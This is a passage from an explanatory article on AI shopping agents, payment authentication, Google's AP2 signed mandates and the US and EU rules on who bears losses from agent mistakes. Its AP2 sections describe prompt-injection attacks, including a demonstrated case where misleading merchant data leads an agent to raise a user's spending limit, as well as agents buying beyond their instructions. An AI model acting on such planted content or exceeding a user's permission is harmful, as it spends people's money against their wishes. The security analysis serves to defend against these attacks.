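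In the first half of 2023, fraud made up 0.031% of the value of payments with European cards, compared with 0.001% for bank transfers. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* also reports that authenticated payments had lower fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, most clearly with cards.

Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication rule may not apply. The missing check probably explains part of the gap, but sales abroad also differ in other ways.

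Comparing authenticated with unauthenticated payments can also understate how well authentication works. Banks check payments that look risky and exempt those that look safe, so authenticated payments may include more attempted fraud from the start. This could help explain the higher fraud rates that the two institutions also found among some authenticated payments, according to Silent Eight's *The Joint EBA/ECB 2025 Payment Fraud Report*. Silent Eight sells software to banks, and its summary is weaker evidence than the institutions' own announcement. Fraudsters may also seek out the exemptions, which A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* suggests is one reason cards account for so many fraudulent payments.

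These figures don't measure how often agents buy the wrong thing. If Ruth's agent misunderstands her and buys twelve bags from an honest roaster, nobody has committed fraud, so the purchase probably won't appear in the statistics.

### A valid approval for the wrong coffee

PSD2 defines authentication as a procedure for verifying a user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument such as a card, as quoted in the EBA's *Clarification of the scope of the term "authentication procedures"* (2026). That definition does not require the bank to check whether the user understood the purchase.

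Suppose the agent picks a 250-gram bag of expensive beans instead of the usual kilogram, and both cost €18 from the same roaster. Ruth's bank shows the right amount and payee, her fingerprint matches, and the authentication code is valid. Dynamic linking can't catch the mistake because it doesn't cover the goods. On a large marketplace, the payee shown may be the marketplace itself, so a change of seller could also go unnoticed.

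The bank also can't tell why the agent chose that roaster. It may have compared twenty shops fairly, believed a fake review or favoured a company that pays the agent's developer a commission. In each case the bank would receive the same request for €18 and the same valid proofs from Ruth.

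## Signed mandates that record what an agent may buy

Bank checks cover the amount and the payee but not the goods. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds the goods to what the buyer approves. AP2 is a published set of rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange during a purchase, and any company may use it. It records the buyer's permission in signed mandates.

Google released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, each of which can be open or closed. Older pages use the names from version 0.1, which had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Roughly, the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate, and open mandates replace the Intent Mandate.

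### Who checks what

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides a purchase among five roles. The table shows who might play them when Ruth orders coffee.

| Role | In Ruth's order | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Ruth's agent | Finds the coffee, fills the basket and drafts the mandates |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen on Ruth's phone | Shows Ruth what she is about to sign and records her approval |
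| Merchant | The roaster | Signs the basket, then checks that the Checkout Mandate matches it and that any limits on items and sellers are met |
| Credential provider | Ruth's wallet | Checks the Payment Mandate, including any limits on amount and payee, before releasing a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles the roaster's card payments | Checks that the token belongs to this basket |

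One company can play several roles. The maker of Ruth's agent might also supply the approval screen and the wallet, for example.

Every role except the trusted surface may use a language model to communicate, but must run its checks in ordinary code. The designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the system, including the one in Ruth's own agent, as a potential attacker. This is sensible for a system that moves money, since even the best models still occasionally obey planted instructions.

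### Tying an approval to one basket

The Checkout Mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the wallet and the payment companies, and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card. Because the two are separate, Ruth's wallet can check the payment without seeing her shopping list.

Separating them creates a risk that somebody could use a Payment Mandate from one purchase to pay for another. To prevent this, the roaster signs a digital description of the finished basket, and software calculates a hash of it. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint, because any change to the basket produces a different code. Both mandates contain it:

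Code in Checkout Mandate = code in Payment Mandate = H(basket signed by the roaster)

H is the hash function. If the roaster replaced the kilogram bag with a 250-gram bag at the same price, the new basket would have a different hash, so the mandates would no longer match it.

A closed mandate covers one finished basket. An open mandate instead contains limits that a future basket has to meet.

### When the user approves the finished basket

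In a human-present purchase, Ruth approves the closed mandates herself:

1. Ruth asks for the usual. The agent puts a one-kilogram bag in the basket for $24, plus $5 for delivery.
2. The roaster signs the finished basket.
3. The agent selects a card from Ruth's wallet and drafts the two mandates.
4. The trusted surface shows Ruth the purchase and asks for something like a fingerprint. Once she approves, it signs both mandates.
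5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the roaster, which checks the mandate against its current basket.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket and takes the payment. The roaster and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Ruth's bank can still ask for a 3-D Secure check along the way.

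This should prevent mistakes like the wrong total that OpenAI's Operator reported for its egg order. Ruth still has to read the screen, but the total comes from a basket that the shop has signed. If the agent changed the total, it would no longer match the signed basket.

According to the documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this flow, since the buyer sees the basket and approves it directly. The main advantage of mandates here is that they give the shop and the wallet evidence of the approval that each can verify without trusting the agent.

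The strength of that evidence depends partly on who signs. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In the first, Ruth's approval screen signs with a digital credential issued to her by an outside organisation that the shop trusts. In the second, the company that provides the agent gets her approval through its app and then signs with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. The second is simpler for Ruth, but the roaster has only the company's word that she approved.

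### When the user sets limits and leaves

Suppose Ruth instead tells the agent to buy one bag of the usual when the coffee runs low, for no more than $30 in total, without asking her again. This is a human-not-present purchase. Under AP2, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks she wants. The trusted surface then shows her the limits, and she approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check. This produces open mandates with limits such as:

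- the roaster's product number for the one-kilogram bag
- a quantity of one
- the roaster as the only seller
- a maximum payment of $30
- an expiry date 30 days away

The open mandates also name a public key belonging to Ruth's agent. Only software with the matching private key can use them.

Two weeks later, the agent works out that the coffee is probably running low. Without involving Ruth, it fills a basket, which the roaster signs, and then drafts closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own private key. The agent sends the wallet the open and closed Payment Mandates so that the wallet can check the payment against Ruth's limits. It also sends the roaster the open and closed Checkout Mandates so that the roaster can check the purchase in the same way.

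The rule for items is strict. In an example from the AP2 documentation, a user allows one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. The shop must reject a basket with both the red and the blue shoes, or with shoes but no socks. In Ruth's case, the roaster would have to reject twelve bags, or one bag and a grinder.

The agent can also hide limits from a company that doesn't need to see them. If Ruth had allowed three roasters, the agent could order from one without revealing the names of the other two.

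### Wishes that don't fit into a limit

These limits work well for Ruth's coffee because a product number identifies it exactly, but many requests are vaguer. One of the designers' examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 defines a limit on the amount but none on the distance from a stage. The agent would have to turn "close" into a list of acceptable tickets, or developers would have to define a new kind of limit.

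A new kind of limit helps only if the shop or wallet can check it. If they don't recognise it, they must treat the purchase as failing that limit. They can then ask the user to come back and approve the finished basket. A shop can also ask for this approval if it isn't sure it can provide what the user wants, for instance because she hasn't named a specific product.

The condition "when the coffee runs low" has the same problem. Ruth's mandates cover the product, the seller and the price, but none of the standard limits can express how much coffee is left. The roaster and the wallet therefore can't check whether the agent is buying at the right time.

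The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, which would make Ruth's limit 3000. But its example limit is 100.50, which looks like dollars. This is probably a slip, but companies that read the number differently could enforce different limits.

### Using the same approval twice

A replay is an attempt to reuse an old approval. The hash prevents anyone from using a closed mandate for a different basket. The shop must also compare the hash with the latest version of the basket, so Ruth's approval fails if the roaster has changed the price since she gave it.

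Open mandates need more protection because they don't yet name a basket. A thief who copied one couldn't use it without the agent's private key. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can pair it with an open mandate that allows more.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers had found ways to reuse mandates in version 0.1, and that version 0.2 added defences.

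The protection is weaker if Ruth's own agent tries to buy two bags with permission for one. After submitting a purchase, the agent mustn't submit another under the same open mandate unless it receives a signed rejection of the first. Ordinary code in the agent's software is supposed to enforce this. The wallet, the card network and the payment processor may also refuse overlapping purchases, but the AP2 documentation doesn't require them to. So Ruth relies largely on the company that built her agent, although the rest of the design is meant to work without trusting the agent.

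Ruth can also allow repeat payments, such as one a week up to a total budget. Whoever enforces these limits has to keep track of earlier payments.

### What other schemes prove about the buyer's intention

In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a related scheme it developed with Google. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), asked how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more".

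The technical summary, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), makes a narrower promise: evidence that the agent stayed within the scope its user had delegated. The scheme, still a draft, has up to three signed layers:

- A credential provider confirms which key belongs to Ruth's device. This lasts about a year.
- Ruth's device signs either a finished purchase, which lasts about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, which lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
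- If Ruth signed limits, the agent signs the final purchase, which lasts about five minutes.

When the agent buys, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant, but not descriptive details such as a product's name, brand, colour or size, which only provide context. If Ruth's request for whole beans appeared only in the description, a bag of ground coffee could pass every automatic check. The record might still help her show afterwards that she had asked for whole beans.

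Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps shops, which often block automated visitors, tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. An approved agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop verifies the signature. This is good evidence of which agent is visiting and that it has come to shop, but it gives the shop little information about what Ruth asked for.

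OpenAI and Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It lets an agent check out at a shop and pay with a token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The token limits how much an agent can misspend. But the 2025 version of the protocol didn't include a record, signed by the user, of what they wanted, so the evidence of their intention is whatever the app recorded when they pressed the buy button.

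These schemes can work together. A shop could use Visa's scheme to recognise the agent and AP2's mandates to check what the agent's user allowed. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, also sees AP2 and Verifiable Intent as complementary, with AP2 defining how users give permission and Verifiable Intent turning that permission into evidence others can check.

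AP2 and Verifiable Intent come closest to proving intention, because the user's own limits are part of what she signs. But Ruth's signature proves only that she approved those limits. The roaster and the wallet provider still have to infer that she wanted this particular purchase.

### From specification to real purchases

Google and Mastercard have both given their designs to the FIDO Alliance. Google said in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the move would keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

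The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that two groups would work on standards for agents. One covers how users delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise those agents. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The other covers payments and has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. Having competitors in the same groups improves the chances of a common standard, though the Alliance accepted the two designs as starting points, not finished standards.

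In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues wrote that no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, not even a prototype, and that Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. The sample agents in the AP2 documentation use mock payment providers, so no money moves. The documentation also describes purchases made in the user's absence as something for the near future.

There are therefore no figures on how often mandates stop unwanted purchases or block wanted ones. Mandates could block wanted purchases often at first. For example, a roaster that changed its product numbers would have to refuse to sell Ruth the coffee she had approved.

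### What a security analysis found

Aviv and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and the financial software company Intuit looked for weaknesses throughout an AP2 purchase, from setting up the agent to storing the receipts. They considered five ways of building the system, including a single agent on each side, several cooperating agents, and a marketplace with many sellers behind it.

They listed 48 threats, which they grouped by what goes wrong:

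| Type of failure | Threats |
|---|---|
| The agent or a mandate no longer reflects what the user meant | 10 |
| The system attributes an action to the wrong person or company | 9 |
| A company relies on the wrong software, service or directory | 13 |
| The system loses track of which approval belongs to which purchase | 9 |
| Nobody can establish afterwards who was responsible | 7 |

Eight of the 48 had a high severity score in at least one of the five designs. The score combines a standard rating of software flaws with a rating of how much an agent's abilities make the problem worse, both out of 10. For manipulation of the information an agent reads before anyone signs, the calculation was:

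(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Scores of 7.0 or more count as high. The factor of 0.97 slightly reduces the result because the researchers had demonstrated these attacks but nobody had observed them in real use. The calculation also assumes that a company has no defences. A high score therefore means that a threat would be serious if ignored, but it is little guide to how often the threat would occur.

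One researcher assigned the original scores. Eight other people then rated 25 of the threats by the same method, and their ratings led to the same severity level 92.5% of the time. This shows the method is consistent, but all eight could share mistaken assumptions about real shops.

A second check compared the list with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to look for security threats. The tool's output at least partially matched 32 of the 48 threats and included nothing that the researchers had missed. Two outside reviewers concluded that the other 16 were also valid and distinct. These results make it less likely that the list contains invalid or duplicate threats, but they are weak evidence that it is complete, because the tool missed a third of the threats on it.

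### Five demonstrations

The researchers had no complete deployment to examine, so they built their own test system and demonstrated all eight high-rated threats in five scenarios. They propose defences for each, but don't report attack success rates or measure how well the defences work.

| What the scenario showed | Main defences proposed |
|---|---|
| A merchant obtained broader spending limits than the user had asked for | Compare the limits with the user's request in ordinary code, and show the exact maximum and any missing restriction |
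| On a shared platform, a competitor used functions reserved for the credential provider | Require each request to prove who sent it and in which role |
| A credential provider gave one shop a payment token belonging to another shop's customer | Keep each shop's records separate and check who is asking |
| An agent fell back to version 0.1 and lost the newer protection against replays | Refuse older versions |
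| False risk information let a payment skip an extra check | Accept risk information only if an authorised source has signed it |

Four of the five concern how companies build and connect their systems, so Ruth couldn't prevent them by reading her screen more carefully. Some may be fairly easy to fix. For example, in the AP2 documentation the trusted surface collects risk information, but the researchers found that Google's sample code let the shopping agent supply it.

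The first scenario is the most relevant to buyer intent. A user asks for one camera for no more than $50. Misleading information from the merchant leads the agent to propose an $80 limit, with no restriction on who can be paid. A check inside the agent should have flagged this, but an update had made it too lenient. The approval screen shows both changes and presents them as room for extra costs at checkout. The user approves, and the merchant then charges $80 for the camera.

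The signatures were genuine, and the screen showed the new limit. Aviv and colleagues conclude from this and the other scenarios that a valid signature doesn't show that a purchase matches the user's wishes if somebody had already manipulated the information that shaped the purchase. Debi and colleagues' shoe experiment with version 0.1 had supported the same conclusion.

The AP2 documentation acknowledges that prompt injection may lead an agent to choose badly, but argues that the user's limits still contain the damage. That defence is reasonable as long as the limits are right. But the agent drafts them, and the documentation doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. In the camera scenario, the manipulation happened early enough to raise the limit itself.

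The proposed defence is for the trusted surface to reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The trusted surface needs that limit to make the check, and if the agent supplies it, the number may be $80 again. Ruth would probably be safer typing the maximum into the trusted surface herself, at least for expensive purchases.

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that companies can use to look for these weaknesses. Across four versions of the researchers' own test system, it found 14 of the 18 threats they checked for. It detected the risk of manipulated information in two of the three versions where they tested for it. They didn't measure how often the scanner raises false alarms, and it hasn't yet been tested on a system that somebody else built.

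### An accidental order with a valid signature

A mandate can block an accidental order or make it look fully authorized, depending on what Ruth has already signed. The open mandate in this table covers one bag of the usual at up to $30.

| What happens | Ruth approves every basket | Ruth has signed the open mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker mistakes a conversation for an order for the usual | The agent can't pay unless Ruth approves | The purchase passes every check |
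| Ida asks for the usual | The agent can't pay unless Ruth approves | The purchase passes every check |
| Ida asks for the usual and a tin of hot chocolate | Ruth can see the hot chocolate and refuse | The roaster must reject the basket |
| A web page leads the agent to add a grinder | Ruth can see the grinder and refuse | The roaster must reject the basket |
| The agent chooses a case of twelve | Ruth can see the quantity and refuse | The roaster must reject the basket |

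When Ruth approves each basket, the approval screen is the main check that she intended the purchase, as it would be without mandates. The signature then prevents anyone from changing what she approved.

With the open mandate, nobody asks her. The agent's key signs the purchase the same way whether the instruction came from Ruth, Ida or a television. The roaster and the wallet can check that the agent had permission to buy this bag, but not whether anyone had just asked for it. A false activation would leave the same signed records as a genuine order, which might make the purchase harder for Ruth to dispute.

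For one bag of coffee, the consequences are mild. The bag arrives early and the open mandate is used up, so the agent has to ask Ruth for a new mandate when the coffee really does run low. The same mistake would be much worse with permission to buy a $900 espresso machine "when there's a good offer".

An earlier expiry date reduces this risk. The open mandates in the AP2 documentation's examples last one hour, while Verifiable Intent allows up to 30 days, which leaves 720 times as long for an agent to use the mandate on an accidental instruction. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. But Ruth doesn't know exactly when the coffee will run out, so a one-hour mandate would be useless to her.

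The agent can also mishear Ruth when she sets the limits. Suppose she says "a bag" and it hears "eight bags". It repeats this back and shows it on the screen, but she is busy and approves it. The roaster must now enforce a quantity of eight and reject a basket containing the one bag she wanted. Her $30 maximum would at least prevent her from buying eight bags, which would cost far more than that. But no basket could meet both limits, so Ruth would get no coffee until somebody noticed the mistake.

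## Spending limits, cancellation and who bears the loss

An accidental order for Ruth's usual coffee could pass every check described so far. The remaining safeguards keep the loss small or let her cancel the order. If those fail too, someone has to pay for the unwanted coffee, and the US rules on who pays mostly date from a time when the typical problem was a card lent to a relative.

### Limits that the agent can't change

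If Ruth tells her agent never to spend more than $50, a language model has to remember and obey the rule. If her card issuer or wallet enforces the same rule, ordinary software declines any payment request that breaks it, whatever the agent's reason for sending the request. Signed mandates can contain similar limits, but a limit on the card also works at shops that don't support mandates.

A cap on each purchase stops an agent from buying a $900 espresso machine, and a monthly cap stops a long run of small orders. Neither would stop it from buying a $19 bag of coffee from an unknown roaster. Blocking that purchase requires a list of permitted sellers, which can be crude. Some controls work by type of shop, so a limit to groceries would still allow thousands of sellers. On a marketplace, the card issuer may see only the marketplace and not the individual seller.

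Ruth could also give the agent its own card token, which she can cancel without replacing the card she uses elsewhere. A single-use token stops working after one purchase, so a second false order would need a new token. Stripe completes agents' purchases with one-time virtual cards, but merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept, PYMNTS reported. A small roaster might prefer to refuse these cards.

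A limit on the agent's token doesn't cover cards that shops have on file, like the one Operator used for the $31 eggs. Ruth would have to cap the card itself or delete it from the shops the agent can use.

The simplest limit is a dedicated checking account with a limited balance, which Aaron Painter recommends in Kiplinger. If the account holds $150 and Ruth has turned off overdrafts and automatic top-ups, the agent can't spend more than that. But a mistaken payment takes her own money immediately, and US law protects debit cards less well than credit cards.

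### What a $50 cap and a $150 cap can save

Suppose Ruth's wallet allows at most $50 per purchase and $150 per calendar month, including delivery. The most she can lose in a month is the smaller of these two amounts:

- $50 × number of false orders
- $150 − what she has already spent that month on genuine orders

| Situation | Most that false orders can cost |
|---|---|
| One false order | $50 |
| Three or more in a month with no genuine orders | $150 |
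| Two or more after four genuine $24 orders | $54 |
| A run that continues past the end of the month | $300 |
| A run that nobody notices for a year | $1,800 |

Without the monthly cap, 20 false orders could cost $1,000. The cap still allows a loss of $300 in two days, because it resets at midnight on the last day of the month. A cap on spending over any 30 days would limit that loss to $150.

The caps also block purchases that Ruth wants. Two bags at $24 plus $5 for delivery come to $53, which is over the purchase cap. If the roaster charged $15 for delivery, each bag would cost $39 and the wallet would decline the fourth order of the month. False orders use up the allowance too. Five accidental bags at $29 each would leave $5, and Ruth would have to buy coffee herself until the month ended.

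The caps hardly matter for ordinary accidents. With a spoken confirmation, the rough estimate was one accidental purchase every 17 years, or about $1.40 a year at $24 a bag. The caps are useful against rare, expensive failures, such as an agent that keeps reordering or a planted instruction to buy something costly. Ruth could therefore set them well above her usual spending and still get most of the benefit. The wallet could also ask her to approve a purchase above the cap instead of refusing it.

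### Time to notice and cancel

A purchase alert, like the one that told Fowler about the eggs, is more useful if it arrives before the shop sends the order. If Ruth's roaster packs its parcels at 4 p.m., she can cancel a false 10 a.m. order at almost no cost to anyone.

If Ruth does nothing, an order awaiting confirmation stops, but an order with an alert goes ahead. With alerts, she doesn't have to act on her 52 genuine orders a year, but she gets an unwanted parcel whenever she misses an alert about a false one. If she caught nine in ten false orders, ten million households like hers would receive about 58,000 unwanted orders a year, compared with 584,000 without alerts. The earlier estimate for phone approval was lower, at 11,700, but it assumed that people rarely approved an accidental order.

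Like a confirmation request, the alert needs to reach Ruth through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent that manages her email might file the alert before she sees it. A delay also doesn't suit purchases needed the same day, such as eggs for tonight.

Shops can use the delay as well. If a television programme set off 5,000 orders for the same product within a minute, a shop that held orders for an hour could spot the pattern and ask those customers whether they meant to buy.

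Once the parcel has arrived, Ruth depends on returns. After the dollhouse story in 2017, Amazon said physical products ordered through Alexa could be returned free. Free returns move most of the cost to the shop, which pays the postage and may not be able to resell the goods. Returns also aren't always possible. The parents of the six-year-old who used her mother's thumb to buy $250 of Pokémon toys could reportedly return only four of the 13 items.

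### What can be undone

| Purchase | Before it is sent or used | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | The shop can usually cancel | Return, by law in the EU and UK, and mostly by shop policy in the US |
| Fresh food and made-to-order goods | Possible for a short time | Often no right to return them |
| Digital content | Sometimes | In the EU and UK, the right to cancel ends once the download starts, if the buyer agreed to that |
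| Flights and hotels | Depends on the fare; US airlines generally have to offer a free 24-hour hold or cancellation if the flight is at least a week away | Usually no refund |
| Bank transfers | Possible if the payment is scheduled for later | The bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or have moved it |
| Cryptocurrency | Only until the network confirms the payment | Only if the recipient sends it back |

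A dollar cap on spending doesn't account for whether the money can be recovered. If an agent spends $200 on a coffee machine from a shop with free returns, the user can get all of it back, but if it sends $50 in cryptocurrency to a stranger, the user probably can't recover the money.

### Returning coffee without giving a reason

The easiest legal remedy for unwanted goods does not depend on whether the buyer intended to order them. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys goods online can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. Britain kept the same rule in its Consumer Contracts Regulations.

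If Ruth lived in Dublin, she could send back an unopened bag, and the roaster would have to refund the €18 and the standard delivery charge. She might have to pay the return postage. She would have this right whether the order came from her, Ida, a television or an agent that made a mistake. Since June 2026, EU online shops have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, so cancelling should take little more effort than ordering.

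The exceptions cover many of the purchases that are already hardest to undo, including goods that spoil quickly, hotel rooms for particular dates and, in effect, plane tickets.

European payment law gives Ruth a separate claim against her bank. Under PSD2, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after she reports it, unless it suspects her of fraud. Showing that somebody used her card isn't enough to prove that she authorised the payment. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if her card was lost or stolen, or the full amount if she was grossly negligent. A bank might well call giving an agent her banking password gross negligence.

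This claim works only if the payment was unauthorised. If Ruth approved €18 with her fingerprint and the bag turned out to be the small one, she consented to the payment and would have to complain to the roaster instead.

Merchant-initiated payments come with another protection. If Ruth let a merchant charge her without fixing the amount, and it charged more than she could reasonably have expected, she generally has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund. Under Berryman's reading, most purchases by agents don't count as merchant-initiated, so they need more checks before payment but may not qualify for this refund.

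### US rules for unauthorised payments

No general US federal law lets people return things they bought online, so if the shop refuses a return, who bears the loss depends on whether the payment was authorised. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card or bank account (Regulation E) |
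|---|---|---|
| A payment is unauthorised if | Whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | Whoever made it had no actual authority, and the customer got no benefit |
| Main exception | None for people given the card, but giving it to them may create authority | Payments by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or login, until she tells the bank to stop them |
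| Most that the customer owes for an unauthorised payment | $50, or nothing if somebody used only the card details online | $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing; up to $500 after that; possibly more if she doesn't report a payment within 60 days of the statement |
| What the customer owes for an authorised payment | All of it | All of it |

Both definitions require that Ruth got no benefit. If she drinks the accidental coffee, she can hardly ask the bank for her $24 back.

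For an online credit card purchase, Ruth generally owes nothing if the agent had no authority and the full price if it had authority, even for the espresso machine.

### When the agent had permission, but not for this

The difficult case is one where Ruth allowed the agent to buy coffee and it bought a $45 grinder.

Under Regulation E, her bank has a strong argument that she is liable. In an example from the official commentary, a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents and concludes that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make". The association represents banks, which gain from that conclusion, but the wording of the rule supports it.

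The exception concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. It wouldn't help Ruth much to argue that software is neither. If the agent is only a tool, Ruth made the payment herself. If the company that runs the agent made it, the exception still applies, because that company is an organisation to which she gave access.

She has a stronger case if she never handed anything over to the agent, as with ChatGPT Wallet. If a payment went through without her approval, the bank would find it harder to argue that she had given the agent her card for that purchase.

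Her case may also be stronger if an attacker was involved. Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief obtained the customer's card or login through fraud or robbery. But an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page gets the agent to pay without obtaining either. A court could decide that the attacker made the payment, or that Ruth's agent did.

Regulation Z leaves more room for argument because it relies on state law to decide who had authority. Ruth never gave the agent actual authority to buy a grinder. The bank would probably rely on apparent authority, which exists when something the customer did makes it reasonable for others to believe that an agent may act for her. An order from her account, with her card and address, looks like one she allowed. Ruth could reply that she did nothing to suggest her agent could buy kitchen equipment.

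Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. No court seems to have published a ruling on this yet. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January 2026 that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents, and that it didn't expect the federal government to act soon.

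### A 1999 law about mistakes made with machines

Ruth might instead argue that she never had a binding contract with the roaster. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Section 10 lets a person cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's "electronic agent" if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

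This fits a customer who types 12 instead of 1 on a website with no review page. It fits Ruth's case badly, because her agent made the mistake and the roaster's checkout probably showed the basket before payment. The outcome is less certain because only software read that page. A court might decide that the roaster had offered a chance to correct the order, or that a chance Ruth never saw doesn't count.

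Ruth would be in a better position if the mistake arose between her and a shop's own assistant. If she told the roaster's chatbot to send "a bag", and it registered "eight bags" and placed the order without showing her anything, she would have been dealing with another party's electronic agent, as Section 10 requires. The shop would probably argue that its software made the mistake, not Ruth, but that argument would make it hard to claim that she had ordered eight bags.

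Section 14 of the same law allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The roaster could use this to argue that Ruth's contract for the grinder is valid. But the section doesn't settle whether her agent had the authority to agree to it.

### Banks rewrite their terms

In the autumn of 2026, several large US banks responded to the uncertainty by changing their rules for customers. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* explains that from 24 November, the bank may block third-party AI tools or treat their requests as if they came directly from the customer. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), citing Wired, adds that this treatment applies even when an agent misunderstands its instructions or exceeds its limits, unless the law protects the customer. The bank also accepts no duty to check whether the customer authorized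 the agent's requests.

Citi went further and now treats everything an authorised agent does as the customer's own act, even if somebody has hacked the agent, according to a Korean report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Citi made the change in an update to its online user agreement that also cautions customers against using third-party agents, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

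Citi's terms may change less than they appear to, because customers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. The terms can't make a customer pay for a hacker's transfer that counts as unauthorised under the Act, and she was probably already liable for one that doesn't. The terms could still discourage valid claims, and the bank could cite them in cases where the law is unclear.

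*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for what agents do.

Other banks prefer to keep agents out. Citi doesn't allow them to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms, though some services can still read account data with the customer's permission, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The banks have also warned regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest, which would hurt the banks but benefit many of their customers.

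### What the card networks and AI companies offer

The large card networks already go further than US law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised payments under the networks' rules, and can also use chargebacks, in which the bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. Merchant fees fund these protections.

But a zero-liability promise for unauthorised payments raises the same question of what the agent had authority to do. A chargeback for missing or misdescribed goods wouldn't help either if the roaster sent the grinder the agent ordered. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* acknowledges that the usual assumptions about intent and liability no longer hold when agents act, but that doesn't settle who pays.

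Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. Such protection could solve the grinder problem because it doesn't depend on whether the purchase was authorised. Ruth would still need to check which agents and what kinds of mistake it covers.

An agent may also choose a payment method with weaker protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices could pay through new systems outside the card networks, such as those based on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. Saving 50 cents on a bag of coffee this way would not be worth it if Ruth lost the chance to dispute the payment. In a survey by PYMNTS, 52% of consumers said they wanted to choose how to pay for a $300 purchase that an agent had arranged.

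It is unclear whether OpenAI or Meta would reimburse a user for an agent's mistake. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the US bank PNC, has argued that AI developers should share responsibility, the Korea Daily reported. That would obviously benefit his bank, but developers are in the best position to prevent many of these mistakes. If Ruth's bank had to pay for every grinder, the company that built the agent would have less reason to improve it.

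### The six banks' warning

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published a joint report on shopping agents. The banks said that customers were enthusiastic about agents, but that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), customers worry that agents may buy the wrong thing or spend too much, and don't know whom to turn to if that happens.

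The report also highlighted agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and agents that steer people towards payment methods with weaker protections. The banks want shops and payment companies to know when an agent is involved in a transaction. They also want agents' decision-making to be more open and customers' data to be better protected.

Disclosure would help with disputes. If Ruth's bank knew that an agent had bought the grinder, it could handle her complaint differently from a report of a stolen card. But disclosure wouldn't determine who bears the loss, and a bank with terms like Wells Fargo's could use it as a reason to refuse a refund.

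British shops face the same uncertainty. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed. The association wants the FCA's Mills Review to address liability.

### Accurate records that don't settle a dispute

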